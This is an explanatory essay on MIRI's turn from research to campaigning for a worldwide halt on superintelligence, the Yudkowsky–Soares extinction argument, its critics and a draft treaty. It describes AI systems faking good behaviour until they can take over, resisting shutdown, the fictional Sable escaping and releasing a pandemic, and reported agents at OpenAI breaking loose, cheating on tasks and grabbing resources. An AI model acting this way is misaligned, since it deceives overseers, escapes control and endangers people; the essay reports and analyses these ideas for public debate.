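# MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares on putting human extinction first in the case against superintelligence

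## How MIRI moved from research to campaigning for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It campaigns for a halt, an internationally enforced stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, meaning AI at or beyond the level of today's most advanced models. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, and Nate Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, presented MIRI's case to general readers. Both expect superintelligence to kill every human if anyone builds it with present methods. They think campaigners should start with that danger, before discussing the jobs AI may take or the crimes people may commit with it. MIRI did technical research for about two decades and turned to public campaigning only after its leaders lost hope that the research would finish in time.

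Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in every kind of mental work, including science, strategy and persuasion. MIRI's 2025 introductory essay, *The Problem*, uses nearly the same definition. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and alignment research is the attempt to prevent that. Extinction means the literal death of every human. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, which could happen with everybody still alive, for instance if people lived comfortably under machines they could no longer overrule. Many people who fear disempowerment do not expect extinction, and much of the disagreement over MIRI's message is about that difference.

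### Two decades of research

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its goal, according to MIRI's own timeline, was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral. After looking into the question, he decided that this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had switched to working on what he then called the "Friendly AI" problem and the field now calls alignment.

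From roughly 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities. Yudkowsky's posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI led to the discussion site LessWrong, and the institute co-founded an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took the name MIRI and concentrated on Agent Foundations, a programme on the mathematical problems underlying alignment. In 2017, worried that powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, it added a line of research that involved more engineering.

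In December 2020 Soares wrote that this second line had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for other plans and writing up why it thought the situation was so bad. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke. The phrase is about how to go on working when defeat looks near certain, and is unrelated to the later argument that AI threatens human dignity.

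### The opening of 2023

MIRI changed course after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, described the shift in its 2024 Mission and Strategy Update, published that January. The models were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which suggested that world-destroying AI might need few further advances, or none. But their release also started a public conversation about extinction, and people outside the field took the idea more seriously than MIRI had expected.

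Bourgon cited a handful of episodes as evidence for this. In March 2023 TIME magazine published an article by Yudkowsky headlined "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model), with an international agreement to enforce it. The article was TIME's highest-traffic page for a week. That May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as a "global priority", on a level with nuclear war and pandemics. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. In November Bourgon attended a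 US Senate forum on AI risk, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

These episodes show that respectable people had begun to talk publicly about extinction. They are much weaker evidence of support for the halt MIRI wanted. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement contains no policy. A signatory could put the risk at one in a hundred and keep building AI, and three of the signatories ran companies that MIRI wanted governments to stop.

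### The January 2024 update

Bourgon set out three objectives. The first was policy work to raise the chance that the major governments agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until human understanding of it has changed drastically. The second was communications, which he described as support for the first. Research came third, and some of the remaining research was meant to support the other two objectives. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called broad public communication and policy change the "new top priority".

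MIRI had always seen how hard an enforceable international agreement would be, and until recently it had put more hope in a technical solution, despite slow progress. By the end of 2023 it had become less hopeful about a technical solution and slightly more hopeful about an agreement. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us", Bourgon wrote, but every other plan MIRI knew of looked worse. If governments would not agree to a moratorium yet, the fallback was an "off switch", the legal and technical machinery that would let them impose one later.

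Time pressure also contributed to the shift. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers forecast how long it would take to reach artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability. The median forecast was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52.

Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in the footnotes with the new order of priorities. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's real advantage over the longer run. She thought the field lacked technical and preferably empirical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies, and she expected more from making those arguments than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

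Readers on LessWrong raised other doubts. One pointed out that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, a small sample for concluding that the problem will not be solved in time. Another worried that if alignment seemed to advance over the next few years, whether or not the progress was real, nobody might listen to other warnings from an organisation known for saying "alignment is hard". A third answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. That seems right as a matter of honesty, but it leaves the strategy vulnerable, because the public would have to tell real progress from apparent progress, and MIRI itself holds that even experts find this hard.

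### The communications plan

In May 2024 MIRI's communications manager published the plan for the second objective. Its goal was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". MIRI wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window (the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme), whereas most campaigners hope to shift it.

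MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. It thought that reaching them alone would be expensive and probably insufficient, so it added the people they ask for advice, above all those with a background in national security. It did not expect to win over most credentialed AI experts and did not think it needed to. The general public came next, since elected politicians follow their voters. Finally, MIRI wanted to keep talking to deeply technical readers, partly because they make the most committed advocates and partly because only they could test its arguments. It planned to use very blunt language throughout, on the theory that a demand this large would not survive the usual political bargaining.

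The plan divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave". Rock is material that stays useful for years, such as a website or a book. Wave is reaction to the news, in interviews and on social media. A newcomer might hear a MIRI spokesperson on a talk show, look for something longer to read, then follow MIRI's accounts and keep encountering the subject. MIRI found gaps nearly everywhere in this cycle and chose to start with the rock. It was considering three projects: a new website for beginners, "a short, powerful book for general audiences", and a detailed online reference for everything the book would have to leave out.

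MIRI also listed what it would not do:

- It would not invest in protests or grassroots organising, which it thought others did better, though some staff marched as individuals.
- It would not focus on demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities that worried it most, it would be too late.
- It would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous. His time, energy and endurance were already a bottleneck, and MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson.

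MIRI has followed this list loosely. The book carried Yudkowsky's name as well as Soares's, and the New York Times profiled him around its release. By mid-2026, the appearances MIRI chose to highlight were almost all by Soares or Bourgon, which is closer to the plan. Its newsletter was also sharing the registration link for a march in San Francisco.

MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence one day, once people know how to do so safely, and it wrote that never building it would be "tragic". Bourgon had said the same in January. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt, however, that people of present intelligence should be attempting alignment. They would rather see humans enhance their own minds first, for example by running a copy of a human brain on a computer, and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. The halt they ask for is therefore temporary in principle, but it has no end date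 and could last for decades.

### Staff, money and the book

The first year produced little that outsiders could see. Mitch Howe, who joined the communications team in 2024, acknowledged in *Communications in Hard Mode* that "We aren't shipping enough yet" (Howe, 2024), and blamed growing pains and very strict standards for what the team could publish. MIRI's end-of-year update also listed few achievements, and a reader asked why donors should prefer MIRI to other organisations. A staff member replied that MIRI had spent the year on hiring, a larger office and long projects not yet announced, and that donors could reasonably wait.

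MIRI had enough savings to wait. It expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, near the bottom of its range since 2019, and to end the year with $16 million in reserve. In its December fundraising post, MIRI (2025) put that year's spending at about $7.1 million and its reserves at $10 million. It also opened its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. The communications team had roughly seven full-time staff, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's central budget projection for 2026 was $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach, the largest item, and $2.3 million for research. That research budget also covered most of MIRI's governance work, so alignment research in the old sense had become a small activity.

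*The Problem*, the first "rock" piece to appear, went up on MIRI's website in February 2025. Rob Bensinger was its main author and Howe a major contributor. They wrote it independently of the book, and a MIRI newsletter called it the institute's "go-to explainer", at least until the book came out. MIRI reposted it on LessWrong that August.

The book was already under way when MIRI published its plan. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) mentions eighteen months of mostly behind-the-scenes effort, which puts the start at about March 2024. Soares announced the book in May 2025 in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, calling it "our big push to get the world onto a different track". It was some 60,000 words long and written for a broad audience. In MIRI's *Yudkowsky and Soares Announce Major New Book* (2025), Bensinger wrote that humanity was racing towards disaster because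 too few people knew of the danger and because some who did were afraid of looking silly. He suggested that a widely read book from a mainstream publisher might help with both problems. Little, Brown published it in the United States on 16 September 2025.

The planned online reference became the book's supplement. Codes at the end of each chapter link to a web page that answers common questions about that chapter and contains longer discussions. MIRI's communications team assembled the supplement, and the Technical Governance Team, which MIRI set up in 2024 to work out how a halt could work, helped draft its sample treaty. In November, the same team released a fuller draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

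### From rock to wave in 2026

MIRI said in a December 2025 post that it would produce less new material, spend more time on the news, and help others who were raising the alarm with their own audiences. The main result so far is AI StopWatch, a news and commentary channel that part of the communications team launched in May 2026. It usually publishes two to five short items a day, and it also has a daily digest and a podcast.

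Howe made the case for it. Over six months, he and his colleagues had collected about 3,400 articles, videos and other media on AI, and he had used Anthropic's model Claude to identify the assumptions behind each one, a method he called crude. In *Against the AI Framing Multiverse*, Howe doubted whether an outsider could form any useful picture from these assumptions, because they contradicted each other so thoroughly, often within one publication on the same day.

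StopWatch covers jobs, robots, privacy and "slop" (cheap machine-made content) as well as extinction. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) acknowledges that this might surprise long-time readers, but says that people who have never thought about extinction may be more willing to hear MIRI's view of it from writers they already follow on other subjects. Howe added that the channel was happy to supply arguments to people with their own reasons for stopping the AI race. Its tagline is still "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction". MIRI's demand has not changed, but it now accepts that other worries can draw readers in, which is partway to what advocates of a broader message have been telling it.

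The rest of the year's output is mostly short and aimed at policy staff. MIRI has published a plain-language summary of the draft agreement, a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation on AI, and, most recently, a memo on why a government may not be able to simply shut down a rogue AI agent. In an autumn post, "Meeting the moment", MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun, citing calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees, a series of incidents with rogue AI, and the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Coxon had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other than about safety.

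## Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction, and the halt they ask for

The book and *The Problem* both argue, in much the same way, that AI will far exceed human ability and pursue goals, that training will give it goals its makers did not intend, that nobody will get a second chance to correct them, and that an AI with the wrong goals will kill everyone. Critics mostly attack the claim that training will produce the wrong goals. The claim that such an AI will kill everyone matters just as much for a message that puts extinction first, because an AI could defeat humanity and still leave people alive.

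### From smarter machines to the wrong goals

In *The Problem*, MIRI starts by claiming that human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI. Once computers can do a task at all, they usually go on to do it far better than people. At the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and was better than any human within three days. MIRI expects more of this, partly because of hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. AIs can also help improve AI, which speeds up further progress.

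MIRI uses "goal" to mean an outcome that a system keeps steering towards, whether or not it has feelings about it. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has no feelings about winning but keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long projects in an unpredictable world has to behave like this, and companies want such systems because they are useful. People who get in the way of such an AI's goal are obstacles to it. Attempts to shut it down or give it a different goal are also obstacles, even if it has no survival instinct, because either would stop it from achieving the goal it has.

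Engineers build a modern AI by running an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. They do not write the AI's goals, and nobody can tell from the numbers what those goals are. Researchers call choosing a safe goal "outer alignment" and getting the chosen goal into the machine "inner alignment". MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem and illustrates it mainly with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting sugar and fat, a craving that once led them to good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. Training an AI to be helpful could similarly produce a goal that leads to helpful behaviour during training but not later.

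In MIRI's view, good behaviour in tests does not show that an AI is safe, because an AI with bad goals would have every reason to behave well until it could take over. You learn little about how someone would use real power by watching them play a board game, especially if they know you are watching. The first real test therefore comes when an AI is first able to take over, and if it fails, nobody is left to learn from the mistake. The book compares this to a space probe whose defects appear only after launch.

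Events in 2026 gave Yudkowsky and Soares some evidence for the middle steps of their argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. The agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Nobody at OpenAI wanted that, and Yudkowsky and Soares predict that such systems would seek resources and access. But people survived and could investigate, and cheating on assigned tasks falls far short of pursuing a fixed goal against all of humanity.

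### Why death and not subjugation

MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow them down, but they could plan carefully, as designers of space probes do, and work with very small machines or engineered microbes that produce results quickly. Humans fighting them would be like an eleventh-century army fighting a modern one. The book has a three-chapter story in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

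Suppose the AI wins. Yudkowsky and Soares still need a reason why it would leave nobody alive, and they have four.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence would not need humans. Some economists' reasoning suggests otherwise, because under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker partner. MIRI answers that the law fails when the stronger party gains more by taking than by trading. People stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and turned the surplus horses into glue. An AI that wanted more research done could build more computers and run more copies of itself.

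Humans also use food, water, air and sunlight, which are useful for almost any project, as is the matter in human bodies. Even if the AI neither hated people nor paid them any attention, self-replicating industry could give off enough heat and waste to make the planet uninhabitable within months.

Having built one superintelligence, people could also build a second with different goals, which might be a real threat to the first.

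The remaining reason is about the AI's final goals. MIRI thinks these are as hard to predict as the results of evolution, since nobody could have guessed in advance that it would produce a creature that prefers its ice cream frozen. MIRI doesn't think this uncertainty makes a good outcome as likely as a bad one, just as not knowing the winning number doesn't give a lottery ticket an even chance of winning. It thinks most goals would be best served by a world with no living people.

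These reasons are not equally strong. If humans are useless, the AI has no reason to keep them, but that alone doesn't give it a reason to kill them. The danger of a rival gives it a reason to take away people's chips and laboratories. Killing everyone would do that, but so might permanent surveillance, which an AI capable of beating all of humanity could presumably manage. The argument from resources looks like the strongest of the four because it doesn't require the AI to decide anything about humans. The AI only has to be indifferent to them and build an industry that grows fast on Earth.

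MIRI argues that keeping humans is unlikely to be the most efficient solution to any problem an AI has, so an AI that does not care about them has no reason to spare them, however few resources that would take. One objection is that an AI that cared about humans even slightly would probably spare them. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could expand into space might leave the planet alone, or keep some people in a sealed habitat, with almost no effect on its other plans. The result would be disempowerment rather than extinction.

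The disagreement depends on whether training leaves some trace of concern for people. MIRI's example of horses is awkward for its case. It says that their survival came to depend on how much people cared about them, and people did care somewhat, which is why there are still millions of horses. Present AIs learn from human writing and human approval, so their goals are hardly a random draw from all possible goals. But a distorted concern for humans might be satisfied by something no human would want, much as a craving for nutrition led to junk food. No experiment so far comes close to settling this. It is reasonable to expect extinction from a victorious AI that does not care about people at all, but Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that an AI would lack all such concern. Scher and colleagues, on MIRI's own governance team, are more cautious than the book's title, writing that permanent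 disempowerment "would plausibly lead to human extinction".

Expert surveys can blur the distinction. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome if AI outperforms humans at every task. Someone who expected people to live on under machine rule could have given the same answer as someone who expected everyone to die.

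### How sure they are

MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that its research leadership would put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of dying from AI, a figure Kraus thinks premature. Soares has lately used milder words. Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, calls the death of everyone "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left.

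These figures measure different things. The book's title is conditional, and it would be true even if nobody ever built superintelligence. A forecast for the next ten years also has to allow for the chance that governments step in or that progress is slower than expected.

Other worried experts give lower numbers. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes a post in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested 10% within twenty years as a figure for governments, though in April 2024 he put the "existential threat" above 50%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, but that includes outcomes other than extinction.

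Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk of extinction is already unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. That seems right, but the figure still affects which remedy to choose. Someone who puts the risk at 10% may hope that slower and more careful development would remove most of it, while someone who puts it above 90% thinks that careful developers would fail too.

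### What the critics dispute

Kraus, who reviewed the book for the national security site Lawfare, thinks it doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before one exists.

On alignment, he points out that companies, unlike evolution, have engineers who can pause the process, run clever tests and change things. Companies can also use each generation of AI to help align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment on its own would already be too dangerous to trust. In the book's online supplement they add that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. This claim is also a problem for their own plan, because somebody would eventually have to judge that the halt can end. It helps explain why they want smarter humans first.

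Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI people can test safely operates under different conditions from one that could kill everybody. Kraus asks why the break between the two should be so clean. However smoothly abilities grow, there must be some first moment at which an AI could win, so they are right that one test can't be rehearsed. But they have not shown that what people learn from slightly weaker systems would be useless at that moment.

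On who would win, Kraus notes that intelligence is not the same as power. Kraus argues that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would have stopped Sable at several points, that cheap AI models could monitor stronger ones for signs of malice, and that billions of other AI agents might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to keep those other agents on their side, and that the agents might conspire with one another. The coordination among agents at OpenAI makes this answer more believable than it was when Kraus wrote, but it does not show that monitoring would fail.

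Kraus's remaining complaint was that people in Sable's story are oblivious to the danger. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when the plague comes. People were more alert in the real world in 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount in their anniversary post that Anthropic had discovered by March that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state, and that in April it announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. By September, they write, AI executives and employees were publicly asking for a slowdown. But they also note that OpenAI's agents were loose from May and that the company did not disclose this until the end of July. Kraus was right that the public would be more alarmed than in the story, though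 OpenAI's delay supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a developer can be slow to tell people what has gone wrong.

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue that MIRI's case cannot be falsified, because an AI's bad behaviour is taken to confirm the theory, while its good behaviour can be explained as biding its time. This criticism is fair for the last steps of the argument, where MIRI itself says that no amount of behavioural testing on weaker systems could prove a superintelligence friendly. It is less fair for the earlier steps, because MIRI's case would be much weaker if AI had stalled at human level in one field after another, or if agents on long tasks had never tried to get round their restrictions.

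The philosopher William MacAskill also reviewed the book and set off an argument about confidence and strategy. In the discussion around *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one contributor puts the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1% to 40% and recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, which combines many technical and political measures that each help a little. People who hold this view can support slowing AI down, but they reject the idea that everything except a ban is close to useless.

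### Why one careful country is not enough

If the diagnosis is right, it does not matter whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds superintelligence. MIRI compares it to a "global suicide bomb" that kills its developer along with everyone else. National rules are therefore not enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Safety reports are not enough either, because they can show that a system is dangerous but don't give anyone a way to make it safe, and less cautious projects can carry on.

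*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, compares four paths the world could take. They include light regulation much like today's and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. The team considers every path unacceptably dangerous except the one it calls "Off Switch and Halt".

Governments would first build the off switch by identifying the relevant companies, tracking their hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance on who may order a shutdown and how. MIRI hopes the off switch will attract people who do not support a ban, because governments could also use it in smaller emergencies, such as malfunctioning AIs flooding the internet with traffic. An off switch prevents extinction only if someone uses it in time. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), humanity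 would then probably impose a long-term halt.

### The draft agreement

The book proposes a treaty to monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research and development that could lead to superintelligence. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues worked out what such a treaty could involve.

The United States and China would lead as the first members of an executive council that could admit others. A technical body would coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to join, either for security and access to permitted AI or because of sanctions. The United States and China would each keep their own means of checking on the other, since neither would take compliance on trust.

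Limits on training use the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into making a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on DeepSeek-R1's scale.

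Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (the Nvidia AI chip the industry usually uses as a unit of computing power) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps half that in practice, so a hidden cluster of 16 would need about four years to reach the prohibited level and about two weeks to reach the lower threshold. The rule is therefore much better at preventing forbidden training runs than unreported smaller ones.

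Intelligence agencies and police would search for the chips by tracing sales, looking for unusual power consumption, carrying out inspections and listening to whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored sites. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might replace some of this monitoring and allow more harmless uses.

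Research is probably the hardest part of the halt to enforce, because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres. Better algorithms let developers get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed limit on training becomes weaker every year. The agreement would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews, and a halt that might last for decades would depend on their finding the prohibited research.

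The coalition would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refuse, and would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence if it had to. An AI-written summary in the MacAskill discussion of what readers would take from the book more bluntly describes governments ready to sabotage or bomb rogue data centres. This willingness to use force follows from Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a single project that escaped could kill everyone. It also means the agreement carries some risk of war.

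Scher and colleagues acknowledged other drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the controls could help authoritarian governments, though they thought the present course was worse in that respect. They believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that further progress could undermine it. They also admitted that the political will did not exist, and set out a version that governments could introduce in stages. In a statement in autumn 2026, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed for MIRI, Scher wrote that people in the policy world had only recently become aware of the danger.

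### Pacing instead of halting

By then, there were several milder rival plans. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The same month, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a proposal for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

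Amodei called for slower progress in September. Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed more cautiously, and the White House objected. In November, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" outlined legislation for the leading developers. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

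A verified slowdown and a halt would use much of the same machinery. Both require governments to know where the chips are and what they are used for, so MIRI's off switch could serve either. The plans differ over what the extra time is for. Pacing makes sense if a few more months or years would let developers learn to align superintelligence as they approach it. MIRI could easily see the problem taking several generations of researchers. If so, a 90-day wait would change almost nothing.

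## Whether to lead with extinction or with a wider set of harms

Campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence disagree about which reason to give. MIRI uses an extinction-first message, which gives human extinction as the main reason not to build it. The usual alternative is a broad-coalition message, which lists extinction alongside harms to jobs, children, liberty, dignity and human control, so that groups with different worries can sign the same statement.

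### MIRI's case for naming extinction

Some people who fear superintelligence have suggested talking about job losses, terrorists using chatbots to make bioweapons, or data centres' water use instead of extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Soares calls this "too clever by half" and gives four reasons.

He thinks it is dishonest, and that people can tell. Someone who argues from a worry they consider secondary tends to argue badly, because the argument doesn't quite make sense even to them. Listeners conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something, and look elsewhere for an ally.

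Soares also thinks it is unnecessary. He has been talking to elected officials since mid-2023, and he describes a dinner where guests "concerned about AI" brought up AI-assisted terrorism. An official there replied that his fears were much worse. The official worried about AIs that improve themselves until they are superintelligent and wipe everyone out, and he thought someone could create them within three years.

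The other two reasons apply even if the indirect approach wins people over. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would leave companies free to build superintelligence. If superintelligence is only a few years away, there is also no time to lead the public gradually from familiar problems to this one. Soares has watched friends in policy warn about bioterrorism for years, and as far as he can tell they have achieved nothing that would prevent superintelligence.

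The point about remedies is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on guesses about what listeners will notice. A law that requires labels on AI-generated video won't slow down AI training, whatever its supporters intended. The dinner is much weaker evidence, because it involved one official, and people have told Soares that officials may be saying what they think their supporters want to hear. He and Yudkowsky also say they have no expertise in politics.

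MIRI had already given three reasons for blunt speech in its 2024 communications plan. It thought that audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and knew when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. It also argued that many other organisations were already building coalitions and making deals, often with staff who agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public, which left room for a more candid organisation. MIRI accepted that it might lose some invitations in the short term. Yudkowsky took the same view before the book came out, telling Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, that the approach might turn some people off, but that someone had to say what was happening and "see how the world responds".

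The argument about a gap supports a division of labour in which MIRI is blunt while others are not. It would no longer hold if everyone copied MIRI, yet by June 2025 Soares wanted nearly everyone to do so. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged people, especially those who work in policy, to say what they believe about AI "loudly and often", and called much of what they were saying cowardly.

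He considers it courageous to call the race to superintelligence "ridiculously risky" and say that humanity shouldn't be running it, or to tell someone that AI is their most likely cause of death. Even someone building superintelligence can speak courageously, he thinks, by admitting that governments should ideally shut down every AI company, including the speaker's own. He considers it evasive to say that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists made bioweapons with AI, that even a very small chance of disaster deserves attention because the stakes are so high, or that companies should manage "tail risks" (unlikely but extreme outcomes).

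Soares objects to the evasive sentences only when the speaker privately believes that the danger is serious. His complaint doesn't apply to someone who worries most about bioweapons and says so, or to a trade union that campaigns on jobs because it cares about jobs.

One reader agreed with Soares that people should speak without shame, but did not believe that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. This reader suggested that the "obvious and sensible" position could be that AI poses a real existential threat and that society should do more about it. Another reader thought speakers shouldn't treat a claim as obvious when their audience has never considered it, because people then wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe. He mostly wanted people to stop sounding unsure of themselves just because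 some colleagues put the risk at 25% and others above 90%. If that is his point, honesty requires each person to state their own main worry, even if it differs from MIRI's message. For many people, that worry is not extinction.

### What happened to SB 1047

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024. He describes it as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. Friends of his helped draft it, and he advised them to be much more explicit that AI threatens extinction and that regulation needs "teeth" to prevent it. By his account, the first drafts had a little force, which the legislature soon removed.

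One of those friends concluded that his advice had been dead wrong. The bill was already slightly too controversial, the friend thought, and might have become law if its supporters had watered it down a bit more. (This view comes only from Soares, who does not name the drafter.)

Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares took these remarks as evidence that politicians saw the bill as meddling in a normal young industry and had not understood that it was about extinction. He thought their suspicion made sense, because people who believed everyone was going to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for annual reports.

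He concedes that the outcome fitted both views and so could not decide between them. I'd be inclined to discount it further.

Cruz and Vance had no vote on a California bill, and the remarks Soares quotes are about regulation in general. A politician who had heard the argument about extinction and rejected it might have made the same points about China and competition. Soares also advised both giving a franker reason and proposing a stronger law, so even if such a bill had passed, nobody could have known which change had helped.

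Soares's reading of another case is equally hard to test. On his podcast, Cruz asked Elon Musk how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was. Cruz was rather dismissive, which some of Soares's friends took as a bad sign, but Soares took it as a good one because Cruz was at least starting to think about the danger. If talk of competition with China means that campaigners have not been blunt enough, and a dismissive question about extinction means that bluntness is working, it isn't clear what a politician could say that would count as evidence against bluntness.

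By mid-2025, the endorsements arriving for the book were "slightly breaking" the drafter's picture of the Overton window. But the drafter still wasn't sure that a franker SB 1047 would have done better, since an approach that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

### The case for a broad coalition

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute released the best-known broad appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. Its signers call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The preamble lists concerns about economic obsolescence and disempowerment first, then losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then national security, and finally "even potential human extinction".

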